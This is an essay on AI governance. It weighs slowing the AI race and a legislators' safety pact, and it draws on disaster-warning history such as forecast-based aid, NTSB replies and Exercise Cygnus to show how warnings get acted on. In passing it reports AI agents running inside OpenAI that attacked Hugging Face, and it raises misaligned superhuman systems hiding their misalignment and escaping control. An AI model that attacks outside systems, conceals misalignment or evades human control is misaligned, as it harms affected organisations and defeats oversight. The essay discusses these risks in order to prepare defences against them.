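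Wiblin wants the AI race to slow while models are around human level, so that companies have time to test them and check their work. Without that time, he thinks it more likely than not that someone will build a superhuman system that is misaligned and able to hide it. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September, Wiener and two other state legislators asked the leading companies to negotiate a shared limit on their pace, verified by third parties, because the legislators expected AI to move faster than governments. The usual objection is that rivals would not stop. Jim Mitre of RAND warned in 2025 that a moratorium could let China or another country get ahead and perhaps turn the technology into a weapon.

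Neither side's main proposal fully addresses the July attack. The agents were running inside OpenAI, so a ban on releasing dangerous models would not have stopped them. Better security at Hugging Face might have stopped them, but it would not have protected their next target. The missing safeguards were control over how a company tests its own models and outside access to check that testing.

Toner suggests one reason the two sides misunderstand each other. She suspects that many people who argue for restricting access because of terrorists and hackers are at least as worried about AI escaping human control, but think misuse sounds more respectable. Their audience then hears a case for permanent and invasive controls on everyone. Toner prefers adaptation as a response to misuse, but accepts that it may fail even against a single threat if the buffer is too short or if water and power companies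 prove very hard to reform. She does not rely on it for very fast progress or loss of control, where she is more open to measures aimed only at the few companies developing the most advanced AI.

That division is sensible. Society must rely mainly on resilience against capabilities that will spread within months anyway. But resilience cannot replace rules for the few laboratories whose unreleased models are the most capable, and those rules need not restrict what everyone else can use.

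### What might get a warning acted on

Committing money in advance is the best-supported way to make warnings lead to action. When the UN paid families before the 2020 floods in Bangladesh, Pople and colleagues (2021) found that recipients were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar families who were not paid. But a badly written trigger can prevent payment. The World Bank's pandemic insurance scheme, set up in 2017, paid nothing for an Ebola epidemic that killed more than 2,000 people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, because the disease had not killed at least 20 people in a second country. An AI fund for repairing hospital networks should therefore pay out on evidence of an AI capability, without waiting for a count of victims.

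Requiring officials to reply publicly to each warning takes little effort and makes them put their reasons for inaction in writing. The US transportation secretary must answer every recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board within 90 days, and the board reports that most of its recommendations are eventually adopted. Replies do not guarantee action, though. In 1970, the board first called for automatic systems to prevent train collisions. Congress did not require them until 34 days after a 2008 crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways took until the end of 2020 to finish installing them.

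Rehearsals reveal weaknesses much more reliably than they lead to repairs. In October 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a simulated flu pandemic, and concluded that the country could not cope with a severe one. By June 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, officials had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations, partly because they had moved staff to preparations for Brexit. After a rehearsal for an AI incident, each repair should have a deadline and a named person responsible for it, and a second exercise should test the work.

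Some measures, such as tested backups and disease surveillance, are useful whatever AI does, so people can support them without agreeing on forecasts. The evidence that preparation pays for itself is fairly strong, but Healy and Malhotra's findings about voters show that this is not enough to get it funded. Attaching such measures to a budget that has to pass may help, as may giving voters a benefit they notice now, such as fewer cancelled appointments when a hospital's computers fail.

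Wiblin advises drafting good laws now so that they are ready for the next shock, because he doubts that Congress will find the votes to override a veto otherwise. The rail law supports this advice. Congress could pass it in 34 days because a rail safety bill was already well advanced when the trains collided. But the plan depends on a shock frightening enough to make politicians act and mild enough to recover from. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's three investigators, wrote in August that she was not sure there would be another warning shot "before it's too late".

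Wiblin also expects that after such an event the public will be angry and many legislators will be new to the subject. Legislators might then pass a careless law or use the occasion to punish companies. A draft written beforehand could include an expiry date, a right of appeal and a duty to publish evidence, all of which are easier to agree on while people are calm.
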